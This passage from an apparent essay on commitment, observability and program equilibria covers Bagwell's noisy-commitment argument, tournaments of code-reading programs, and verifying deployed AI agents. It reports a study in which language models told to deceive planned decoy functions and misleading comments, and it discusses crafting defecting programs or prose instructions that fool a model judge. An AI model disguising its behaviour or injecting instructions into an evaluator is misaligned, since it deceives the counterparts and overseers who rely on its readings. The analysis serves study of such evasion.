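This procedure has no mediator's rule to inspect and no draw to hide. Each player needs only its own payoffs and a record of past play. But the players can't choose which correlated equilibrium they approach, and the frequencies of play may drift within the set of such equilibria without settling on one. No player makes a commitment that the others could rely on. The procedure guarantees only that, over the long run, Ashby couldn't have done much better by replacing one action with another every time it was played. A rival that knew the procedure and the record could still compute how likely Ashby was to yield in the next round, and dare whenever that chance was above two-thirds.

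## How accurately a commitment must be observed

Hart and Mas-Colell's players only adapt to each other, so neither has anything to announce. A player who moves first can sometimes do better by choosing an action it would otherwise avoid, because the other player then has to adapt to it. This works only if the other player learns of this choice in time. How reliable that information must be depends on whether the first player committed to an action or to a rule for responding to others, and on whether the other player can ignore what it learns.

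### Moving first and being seen

Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 that a firm can earn more by fixing its output before its rival does than by fixing it at the same time. Thomas Schelling extended the idea beyond markets in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled the book's central idea, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit him with two conditions for a commitment to be worth making. It has to be irreversible, and the player has to communicate it reliably, so that the rival learns what the commitment is and believes that the player can't back out.

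Suppose Ashby and Brook both want to open charity shops in the same town. Ashby can open many (H) or few (L). Brook can hold back (h) or launch a chain of its own (l). Ashby's payoff comes first:

| | Brook holds back (h) | Brook launches (l) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ashby opens many (H)** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Ashby opens few (L)** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose at the same time, Ashby gets 1 more from L whatever Brook does. Brook expects this and launches, so both get 4. If Ashby instead signs its leases first, where Brook can see them, Brook's best reply to H is to hold back, and its best reply to L is to launch. Ashby gets 5 from H and 4 from L, so it chooses H and opens many shops. Brook gets 2, and would have been better off if it had been unable to see the leases and Ashby had known this.

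According to *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016), the economist Kyle Bagwell used these payoffs in his own example, although his players were firms choosing how much to produce.

### Bagwell's argument

Standard models of commitment assume that one player moves first and that the other observes the move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) keeps the order of moves but makes the observation imperfect. Suppose a surveyor tells Brook whether Ashby has chosen H or L, and is wrong one time in ten.

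There is no equilibrium in which Ashby is certain to play H. In such an equilibrium, Brook's strategy would be a best reply to H, so Brook would treat a report of L as the surveyor's mistake and hold back anyway. Ashby could then do better by opening only a few shops and collecting 6. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one without any commitment, where Ashby plays L and Brook launches regardless of the surveyor's report.

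A more accurate surveyor doesn't help. Even with an error rate of one in a million, Brook would still treat a report of L as an error, because it is certain that Ashby has played H. Only a surveyor who never errs makes a difference, since a report of L then proves that Ashby has departed from its plan. Bagwell concludes that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

### The reply from mixed equilibria

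*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) objects that the conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In Bagwell's game, one such equilibrium is close to the outcome with perfect observation whenever the noise is small.

1. Ashby plays H with probability 0.9. A report of L can then arise in two ways: Ashby played H and the surveyor erred (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or Ashby played L and the surveyor was right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). These are equally likely.
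2. Brook gains 1 by holding back if Ashby played H and loses 1 by holding back if Ashby played L. After a report of L, it is therefore indifferent. After a report of H, it is almost 99 per cent sure of H and always holds back.
3. Suppose Brook holds back with probability *q* after a report of L. If Ashby plays H, Brook holds back with probability 0.9 + 0.1*q*, which gives Ashby 4.8 + 0.2*q*. If Ashby plays L, it gets 4.2 + 1.8*q*.
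4. Ashby is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so *q* is 0.375. Ashby then gets 4.875.

Ashby therefore gets 4.875, close to the 5 it gets with perfect observation and well above the 4 it would get with none. Ashby occasionally plays L, and if it never did, Brook would ignore the surveyor's reports and the commitment would collapse in the way Bagwell describes.

With an error rate of ε, Ashby plays H with probability 1 − ε and gets 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε):

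| Error rate | Ashby plays H | Brook holds back after a report of L | Ashby's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.375 | 4.875 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 4.5 |

The table stops at an error rate of 25 per cent because this equilibrium disappears above it. Turocy computed the equilibria at every whole percentage and found one with a high chance of commitment only when the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate, or at most 25 per cent, in which case Brook can take each report to mean the opposite. Playing L saves Ashby 1, and Ashby gains 2 if Brook holds back, so Ashby has a reason to play H only if switching to L would make Brook at least 50 percentage points less likely to hold back. With an error rate of ε, the switch can change that probability by at most 1 − 2ε, which is less than one half when ε exceeds a quarter. The translucency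 threshold of one third came from the same comparison with different payoffs.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, obtain a similar result for any number of leaders and followers. In games without special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one of the reasonable outcomes under perfect observation has equilibria close to it when the noise is small.

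### Which equilibrium players reach

The reply shows only that commitment can survive noise. With a 10 per cent error rate, the shop game has three equilibria. Besides the two already described, there is one in which Ashby plays H only 10 per cent of the time and gets 4.125. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, and it selects the one that gives Ashby 4.875.

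Players who learn by trial and error may settle on the equilibrium without commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, study populations of leaders and followers who gradually change their behaviour in a game with the same payoff differences. Nearly all the learning processes they examine can lead to that equilibrium, and several always do. For a broad class of processes with occasional random experiments, it is the only long-run outcome once the experiments become rare enough, provided the population is larger than 1/ε (more than ten players at a 10 per cent error rate). That equilibrium has an advantage because every player would lose by leaving it. In the equilibrium that gives Ashby 4.875, both players are indifferent between some of their options, and whether they return to it after a small drift depends on the details of the learning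 process. The only process that always leads to commitment has players respond at once to the exact current state of an infinite population, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

Huck and Müller tested the question on students in Berlin, with payoffs that are a rescaled version of Bagwell's. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope. A draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong choice on the outside, and followers had to respond before opening it. Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds and never met the same follower twice. The number who chose the equivalent of H was:

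| Error rate | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

At first, noise discouraged commitment, much as Bagwell's argument would suggest, but with experience more leaders committed. (Huck and Müller think that some leaders in the version without noise varied their choices out of boredom.)

The followers' behaviour helps to explain this. In the version with 10 per cent noise, followers who received a report of L held back only 7 times out of 48, or 15 per cent, whereas the mixed equilibrium requires 37.5 per cent. They were right to trust the reports, since only 2 of the 48 were false. Against these followers, H was worth about 4.7 on the shop game's scale and L about 4.5.

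Bagwell's follower ignores the evidence because it is more certain of the leader's plan than of its own observation. Real followers seldom know the plan that well, and even a small doubt about it can make the evidence worth following if that doubt exceeds the observation error rate. Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 paper by Adolph which shows that commitment regains its value if players also make mistakes in carrying out their choices. Suppose Ashby intends to play H but ends up with L 5 per cent of the time, and the surveyor errs 1 per cent of the time. A report of L is then correct with probability 84 per cent, so Brook should act on it. Ashby therefore has a reason to intend H every time, without randomising.

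### When looking costs something

A cost of observation can have the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's, even a small cost of observing the leader's action reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the action were unobservable. A follower who already knows what the leader will do won't pay to find out. As with noise, commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

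When each player has only two actions, a mixed equilibrium again preserves the value of commitment. Suppose Brook can pay 0.1 for a perfect report. If Ashby plays H with probability 0.9, Brook is indifferent between buying the report and holding back without it. If Brook buys it half the time, Ashby gets 5 from H and an average of 5 from L. Ashby therefore keeps the whole benefit of commitment, and as with Alice's inspections of Bobble, an occasional lapse gives the other side a reason to look. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) similarly proves that contests in which the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

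### Committing to a probability

Ashby could do even better by committing to a random choice. Suppose it commits to playing H with probability 0.6, and Brook has to decide before seeing which action came up. Brook expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from launching, so it holds back, and Ashby averages 5.4. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a leader who can commit to probabilities always does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the game without commitment.

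A surveyor who counts shops cannot give Brook the information it needs, however accurate the count, because one observation of the action shows which way the draw went but not the probabilities behind it. Brook would need the text of the program that makes the choice, many independent runs of it, or a proof about it. The more Ashby tries to gain, the more accurate Brook's information must be. At a probability of 0.51, Ashby would average 5.49, but Brook would launch if its estimate were two percentage points too low. At 0.6, Brook's estimate could be almost ten points too low and it still would not launch.

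### Threats and promises that nobody sees carried out

Anyone who sees Ashby's many shops sees the commitment itself. But part of a conditional commitment concerns what Ashby would do in situations that may never arise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, `match` and `prove` both amount to a promise to cooperate if the other player does and a threat to defect if they don't. If both players cooperate, an observer sees only the promise carried out.

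Suppose Ashby's delegate has met 1,000 partners, all of which cooperated, and has cooperated every time. This record fits `prove` and a constant cooperator equally well. Brook can get 2 by cooperating, or 3 by defecting if the delegate would still cooperate. To choose, Brook has to know whether the delegate would respond to a defection. The record contains no defections, so another 1,000 encounters of the same kind would not show this. Even a forecast that has been right every time doesn't help Brook, because it has been right only about how the delegate treats cooperators.

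A few defections would be far more informative. Brook gains by defecting only if the delegate's chance of defecting in response is below one third. If the chance were that low, and the delegate drew afresh each time, the probability that it would defect against three defectors in a row would be less than 1/27, or about 4 per cent. But the better the threat works, the less often anyone tests it, and each tester gets 0 instead of 2. The mixed equilibrium in the shop game doesn't have this problem, because Ashby regularly lapses and sees how Brook responds to reports of L.

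Assuming that Ashby is rational gives Brook only limited help in working out the missing response. Halpern and Pass prove that if players believe only that the others are rational in the play that actually occurs, any individually rational outcome can be an equilibrium in their model. A punishment that never takes place can't conflict with this belief, so players may believe in punishments that no sensible person would carry out. Their stricter requirement also covers responses to a change of plan and so excludes such punishments, but Brook can't assume that the requirement holds when it faces a program.

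In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept from Fudenberg and Levine that Duclaux and colleagues mention as another way to model partial information, each player's beliefs agree with everything it observes but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Two charities can defect against each other for years because each wrongly believes that cooperating would not stop the other from defecting. Reading the other's program, running it against a defector, or seeing a proof about its responses could correct the mistake.

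### When both sides submit rules

Errors do much less damage if both players submit programs and each program receives information about the other. In a noisy version of `match`, for example, the charities agree on a program, and a registry reports to each submitted program whether the other is the agreed one. Each report has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The agreed program cooperates if the report is positive and defects otherwise.

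If both charities submit the agreed program, each program cooperates 90 per cent of the time and each charity averages 1.8. If Brook submits anything else, Ashby's program cooperates only 10 per cent of the time, and Brook gets at most 0.3. Submitting the agreed program therefore remains an equilibrium, and neither charity has to randomise over which program to submit. This holds until the error rate reaches 40 per cent, when Brook would get 1.2 from either the agreed program or its best alternative.

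Bagwell's argument doesn't apply here, although Brook is as certain of Ashby's choice as before. Brook knows that a negative report about Ashby must be an error, so it learns nothing from the registry. But if Brook's program ignores the registry, it is not the agreed program, and Ashby's program will probably receive a report that it isn't. In the shop game, Brook could ignore the surveyor's reports because nobody checked whether it used them.

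### Programs that receive beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues offer a general model of programs with incomplete information about each other. Both players choose from the same finite set of programs. Each program receives a *belief* instead of the other program's text. The belief lists the programs the other player may have submitted, with a probability for each. A *transparency map* specifies which belief the opponent's program receives for each program a player might submit. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the program actually submitted, this is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the player submits, the opponent's program learns nothing, and the players are in effect choosing actions in the original game.

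Duclaux and colleagues give a program a threshold, which they call *caution*, for acting on a belief. The program works out which of the listed programs it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least as high as its caution. Suppose `prove` receives a belief that puts 60 per cent on a copy of `prove`, 30 per cent on a constant cooperator and 10 per cent on a constant defector. It would cooperate with the first two, which add up to 90 per cent, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 1. Under this rule, `prove` loses its guarantee against exploitation because its proofs, though still sound, may be about programs that it isn't facing.

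A given program always produces the same belief, so the belief may be vague but, unlike the surveyor's errors, it doesn't vary at random. The programs also apply their rule to whatever belief they receive, whereas Bagwell's follower would reject it on the ground that the follower already knows what the other side has done.

### Undetectable deviations

Partial information is worth nothing if a player can change its behaviour without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief that its program might receive and every action, there is another program that

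- gives the opponent exactly the same belief, and
- takes that action on receiving that belief.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs provably have exactly the same outcomes as the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose both programs cooperate in equilibrium. Ashby could replace its program with one that looks the same to Brook's but defects on the belief it is about to receive. Brook's program would receive the same belief and still cooperate, so Ashby would get 3 instead of 2. The same argument shows that in any game, each player's action must be a best reply to the other's. Conversely, a program that always plays its part in a Nash equilibrium needs no information, so those outcomes remain equilibria at every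 level of transparency.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if one player can deviate undetectably, even if the other is fully transparent. If Ashby can do so, its program must defect in any equilibrium of this kind. Brook would then get −1 by cooperating and can guarantee itself at least 0 with a program that always defects, so it defects too.

The amount of information disclosed is therefore a poor guide to whether a commitment will be effective. A registry might list a program's developer, its base model, its length and all but one of its ten thousand lines. If the missing line can be "return D", Ashby can match every listed detail and still defect. A single reliable fact about how the program responds to cooperators would be more useful. But the theorem gives only a condition under which transparency fails. Even when deviations are detectable, the other side must respond strongly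 enough to make them unprofitable.

### The eight-program experiment

Duclaux and colleagues reused the eight programs from their population simulations to find out how much transparency is needed for cooperation. With full transparency, these programs have equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in between, in which both programs cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit `prove` with a probability of at least one ninth, and no other program is indispensable.

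Duclaux and colleagues then blurred the programs' view of each other in two ways. *Behavioural* signals make two programs hard to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, and *syntactic* signals do so if a few edits would turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other. In both cases, the transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They varied this level in steps of 0.01 at nine levels of caution, listing the equilibria and rerunning the population simulations for each combination.

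Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed much less transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. At a caution of 1, where a program cooperates only if it is certain, both kinds of signal had to identify the opponent completely. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where they cycled without settling.

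So programs can cooperate while knowing little about each other, if they act on a probability. The exact figures deserve less weight. The change is abrupt at least partly because the programs' own rule switches from defection to cooperation as soon as a total passes a certain value. A program that cooperated with a probability equal to that total might well show a more gradual change. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold for one kind of signal was also twice that for the other, so the transparency level doesn't measure how useful a signal is.

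The small set of programs matters more. With only eight possible opponents, players can infer a lot about behaviour from a hint about the text, because nobody can submit a defector that looks like a cooperator. Suppose each program had a twin that sends the same signal but always defects. Any player whose program was due to cooperate could substitute the twin unnoticed, so there would be no cooperation in any equilibrium where each player chooses one program with certainty. Owners who can write any program they like are closer to that situation than to the one in the experiment, especially if the signal measures only how similar two texts look. To sustain cooperation among them, the signal would have to depend on something that a defector can't imitate.

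The thresholds also assume that a proof that a search has failed doesn't fit within the search's own budget, which the Lean proofs left open. If it does fit, the programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no longer a single level at which cooperation begins. More information may not always help. A clearer signal can expose a deviation that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but it also changes every program's input, and so may change how programs behave towards partners that haven't deviated. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether an outcome that programs can sustain at one level of transparency always survives at a higher one.

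## Whether agents can get from a program's text to its behaviour

The eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiment never had to interpret unfamiliar code, because the researchers had already worked out how each would treat the others. An agent that receives a stranger's program has to work this out itself. Programs written by hobbyists did this badly in 2013. Language models now do it fairly well for short programs that weren't written to mislead them, but there is much less evidence about deceptive programs.

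### Two tournaments

In 2013, members of an online forum entered 21 programs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each program was a function written in the programming language Scheme, and it played every other program once. In each match, it received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose whether to cooperate or defect. A program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, so that nobody would gain by failing to answer.

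The three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as a sign that attempts at analysis failed thoroughly, but luck also affected the rankings. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, a spread almost as wide as the gap between first place (39) and fourth (34). When a participant reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, the winner dropped to third and the other two random programs to sixth and seventh.

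Neither of the new leaders got ahead by understanding its opponents. In the original tournament, one had defected against everyone except the three unconditional cooperators, which it could have exploited safely. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that tried to run it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The other was supposed to cooperate with programs that simulated it properly, and its author had expected plenty of mutual cooperation, but it defected against everyone.

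Searching for particular words worked no better. One entry looked for terms such as "eval" and "quine" (a program that outputs its own text). It cooperated with a defector whose code contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with a plainer defector because none of the words appeared. One commenter thought that the most serious entrants had concentrated on outwitting each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. People wrote their entries in their spare time, so the tournament is limited evidence about what a program can learn from another's text.

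A successor tournament in 2014 avoided the problem by giving the programs a built-in way to run each other. The organiser, tetronian2, switched to Haskell and did not let programs view each other's source code. In the discussion under *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, a reader objected that running a program reveals much less than analysing its code, and that programs could no longer recognise copies of themselves by comparing source code. The organiser agreed and explained that the restriction was deliberate. The eleven programs entered played a repeated game, so they could also use each other's past moves, and at least one relied on those moves and never simulated another program.

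### Language models as readers of code

None of these programs could read unfamiliar code in the way a human programmer can. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, with an average length of 76 lines, and asked each model whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To find out whether the models relied on helpful names, they repeated the test after replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string. Some of the results were:

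| Model | Correct with original names | Correct with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The best models scored only a few percentage points lower without the names, so they must have followed the logic of the code to some extent. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better.

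The 88 per cent score has to be judged against the share of programs that cooperate throughout. Mistral Small scored below 50 per cent when it answered immediately, possibly because it gave the same answer nearly every time and that answer was wrong for about 60 per cent of the programs. If so, always giving the opposite answer would have been right about 60 per cent of the time, without reading any of the programs.

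The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that make random choices. Some of those errors may be unavoidable because, as with mixed-strategy simulation, the text gives the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. A program that defects with probability 5 per cent in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting about 60 per cent of the time. Even someone who understood its code perfectly would therefore be wrong about whether it defects in about 40 per cent of ten-round runs.

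Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds. For a question about one known opponent, running the program is evidently quicker and more reliable than having a model read it. Reading would be more useful for checking whether the code contains a special case for an opponent nobody has thought to test, or for proving something about all opponents. The benchmark includes no such questions. It also doesn't distinguish a program that always cooperates from one that cooperates only until the other side defects, because both cooperate in all ten rounds against a cooperator. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent able to recognise conditional cooperation could reciprocate it, but their benchmark doesn't test for that ability.

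An agent can also combine reading a program with running it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a language model the opponent's source code and ask it to write the best program to play against it. They then run the two programs, return the scores and any errors to the model, and let it revise its program. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. The players in such games largely want the same thing, so neither has much reason to hide what its program does.

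### Models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for games in which the players' interests conflict. Two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program, the programs played ten rounds, and each model then saw the other's code and wrote a new program. One match consisted of ten such cycles. The researchers gave the models one of three goals:

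- to maximise their own score,
- to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or
- to maximise it using deception wherever that helped.

The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can pick up coins of either colour. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

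The programs could examine each other's code during play, but they did this most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In later cycles, the models instead read the opponent's previous program before play and wrote a new program in response, often one that reacted only to the opponent's moves. A second model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs written after the first cycle as showing no sign of responding to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat.

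Models told to deceive did not score much higher than the others, although they tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely. All three types scored highest against the cooperative type, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

In the ninth cycle of a Coin Game match, one of the deceptive models planned a program that would try each possible move, work out the opponent's reply and choose the best result. It also planned to disguise this with a decoy function and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". However, the instructions for the coding step forbade comments, and the finished program contains neither the comment nor the decoy. The loop that predicts the opponent's reply is visible in the code. GPT-4o could read the models' written plans when it classified programs as feints, but the opponents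 could not. The count of feints therefore shows how often models tried to mislead, but not how often they would have fooled a reader who had only the code.

In the population experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs between the three types to calculate which would spread if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the models that maximised their own score took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria. That label is rather generous, because the experiment compared only three sets of instructions given to one model, not every program a player might submit.

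In a further experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on a text beforehand. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in the next 305 times out of 306. The programs therefore tolerated differences in wording that would have made `match` defect. But both models had the same instructions, which included a suggestion to fall back on something like tit for tat, and neither was trying to exploit the other.

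### Strategies in prose

If a program's only job is to send the opponent's code to a language model and act on the answer, there may be little point in writing it as a program. Glass therefore has players submit short documents in ordinary English. In each encounter one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's document requires. Each of nine strategies met every strategy, including itself, in both roles, which makes 81 decisions:

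| Strategy | Shares if the recipient | Takes from | Strategies that share with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | would share with Mirror | Selfish | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | is cooperative, but not too generous to others who take | everyone except Mirror, Conditional cooperator and itself | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | would share with an unconditional cooperator | Coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 7 | 57.7 |
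| Conditional cooperator | shows norms of reciprocal cooperation | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | seems kind or cooperative | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | would share with copies of itself | Selfish | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | decides in a way that depends non-trivially on its recipient | Generous, Selfish | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | (always shares) | nobody | 5 | 48.1 |
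| Selfish | (never shares) | everyone | 1 | 40.4 |

The scores use a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. On this scale, a dictator gives up 0.68 by sharing and the recipient gains 3.43. A strategy therefore loses about five times as much by being misread as uncooperative as by sharing with someone who didn't deserve it.

Glass had two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, make the same 81 decisions. They agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. This agreement looks slightly less impressive without the easy cases, since applying "I always TAKE" requires no judgement. All five disputed decisions were among the 49 in which both strategies were conditional, so at least one model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on about a tenth of those.

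A single disputed decision can greatly change a program's ranking. The models disagreed about whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to others who take, which would make it a target for Cooperation coalition, and the majority decided that it is. With the opposite decision, Anti-exploiter would have scored 3.43 higher and tied with Mirror for first place instead of coming fifth, without any change to its own text or decisions.

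This supports Glass's view that legibility depends on both the strategy and its reader. A strategy is legible to a group of readers if they classify it in line with its behaviour, so the same document may be legible to one group but not to another. A reader can also fail to give any verdict. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight of the decisions involving Chivalry's harmless text, apparently because they misclassified it as a cybersecurity risk, so another model made those decisions.

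Mirror raises a different difficulty. When it meets its own copy, each shares if the other would, so the text is equally consistent with both sharing and both taking. Two programs that ran each other would never finish. The model acting as judge decides that both share, because Mirror resembles tit for tat and its author presumably meant it to cooperate. Glass accepts that logic alone doesn't require this answer, and attributes it to the judge rather than the strategy. Players who rely on Mirror therefore also rely on what a particular model thinks its author wanted.

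Accurate reading doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because their generosity makes taking profitable, and Chivalry punishes any agent that does so. Each reads the other correctly and takes from it, although both share with Mirror and with their own copies.

The study has a single author and only nine strategies, whose documents total about five hundred words. Its setting also removes much of the gap between text and behaviour, because a strategy does whatever the judging model decides, so the judge cannot be wrong about its behaviour. The comparison between models is more useful evidence, since it shows how well one model can predict what another will do with the same instructions.

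### Texts chosen to mislead a reader

A reader that is right 88 per cent of the time would be accurate enough for the two charities if its errors were random. Suppose Ashby's delegate asks a model whether Brook's program will cooperate, and cooperates only if the model predicts cooperation. If the model is right with probability *a* about cooperators and defectors alike, Brook averages 3*a* − 1 by submitting a program that always cooperates and 3(1 − *a*) by submitting one that always defects. Cooperating is better for Brook whenever *a* is above two-thirds. At 88 per cent, Brook would get 1.64 by cooperating and 0.36 by defecting.

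But Brook can choose its program with the reader in mind, so we can learn little about the program it will pick from an average over a library of programs. If there is even one defecting program that the model always predicts will cooperate, Brook can submit that program and earn 3.

Brook may find such a program quickly. It could write defecting programs, show each one to the same model, and submit the first that passes. If the model had an independent 12 per cent chance of misjudging each program, Brook would have a 92 per cent chance of finding one that passes within 20 attempts. Ashby could try to keep its choice of model secret, but in a program game Brook can read the code of Ashby's delegate and see which model it consults. Reading the code lets Brook verify Ashby's promise, but it also helps Brook evade Ashby's inspection.

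Ashby could consult three models and cooperate only if all of them predict cooperation. If the models' errors were independent, a given defecting program would pass less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Honest programs would fail about 32 per cent of the time, but Brook would still do better by cooperating than by defecting. The protection would be much weaker if the models tended to misjudge the same programs, as they might if they were trained on similar texts. Agreement among Glass's three models doesn't show whether they share errors, because models can agree on wrong answers too.

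Neither study tests readers against texts tuned to fool them. The programmers who wrote the library programs were trying to win games against other programs, and had no reason to deceive a language model. Glass acknowledges that misrepresented strategies would change the results and leaves them out. A prose strategy might even contain instructions to the judge, for example to disregard the dictator's rule and share. Such instructions can't mislead a sound proof checker or a program that merely compares two texts.

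Before the deadline for the first tournament, in 2013, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but kept the code secret. A commenter suggested that the announcement was misdirection and that the real program defected against exactly those programs. The other entrants had only the description when they wrote their own programs, so they couldn't check either claim.

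The problem is harder when the delegate is a language model, because another model can't trace its weights the way it can trace 76 lines of code. A reader could instead study the instructions that the delegate's owner gave it. The judges in Glass's tournament did roughly this, and they agreed on nearly every decision. But those instructions were short, and each decision was a choice between two actions, made after reading one other document. An agent that negotiates for a week takes in thousands of messages that don't appear in its instructions, and a small difference in how it interprets an early one can affect everything it does afterwards.

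## Whether the program inspected is the one that acts, and what can be proved of it

Even a perfect reading of a delegate's instructions helps Brook only if that delegate is the one that decides about the grant. The rules of a program game guarantee this, because an umpire runs only the submitted texts. But when Ashby runs a language model on its own computers, it could show Brook one program and run another, or run the same model with an extra line of instructions. Brook therefore needs evidence that the program it inspected is the one that acts. It also needs to know what that program will do, which is hard to prove for a large neural network.

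### What can change in a deployed agent

A deployed language-model agent has several parts, and a change in any of them can change its decisions:

- *Weights.* The owner can retrain the model, or store its weights with fewer bits to save money, which engineers call quantisation.
- *System prompt.* These are the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- *Tools.* The model acts on what its search engine or bank interface returns.
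- *Memory.* Stored notes and earlier messages are part of the model's input.
- *Sampling settings.* These control how the model turns its probabilities into words.
- *Updates.* The owner can change any of the other parts after the inspection.

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse without changing any model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the added line, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

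Anthropic wasn't trying to hide anything. If Ashby were, no inspection of the weights alone would detect a line in the system prompt telling the model to refuse all grants.

### Publishing a hash

The easiest way to bind Ashby to a particular file is to publish the file's hash, the kind of cryptographic fingerprint Ashby used earlier for its short delegate. If Ashby gives Brook the weights, Brook can compute their hash and compare it with the published one. Ashby can also bundle the weights with the system prompt and the tools' code, so that one hash covers them all. Ashby doesn't have to repeat this work for each check. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns cryptographic proofs about how a model was trained, the developer likewise commits to the released weights once and reuses the commitment in later audits.

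A matching hash shows that the file is the one Ashby published, but gives no evidence about which file Ashby's computers are running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this problem in commercial services, whose providers can save money by secretly using a different model from the one they advertise.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a sealed environment that the machine's operator can't read or alter, and can sign a report about what they have loaded. This is called *attestation*. In systems like the one that *C8s* (2026) describes, it works roughly as follows:

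1. Before the operating system starts, a secure part of the processor computes a hash of the firmware, the core of the operating system, the initial files and the programs.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key rooted in the hardware.
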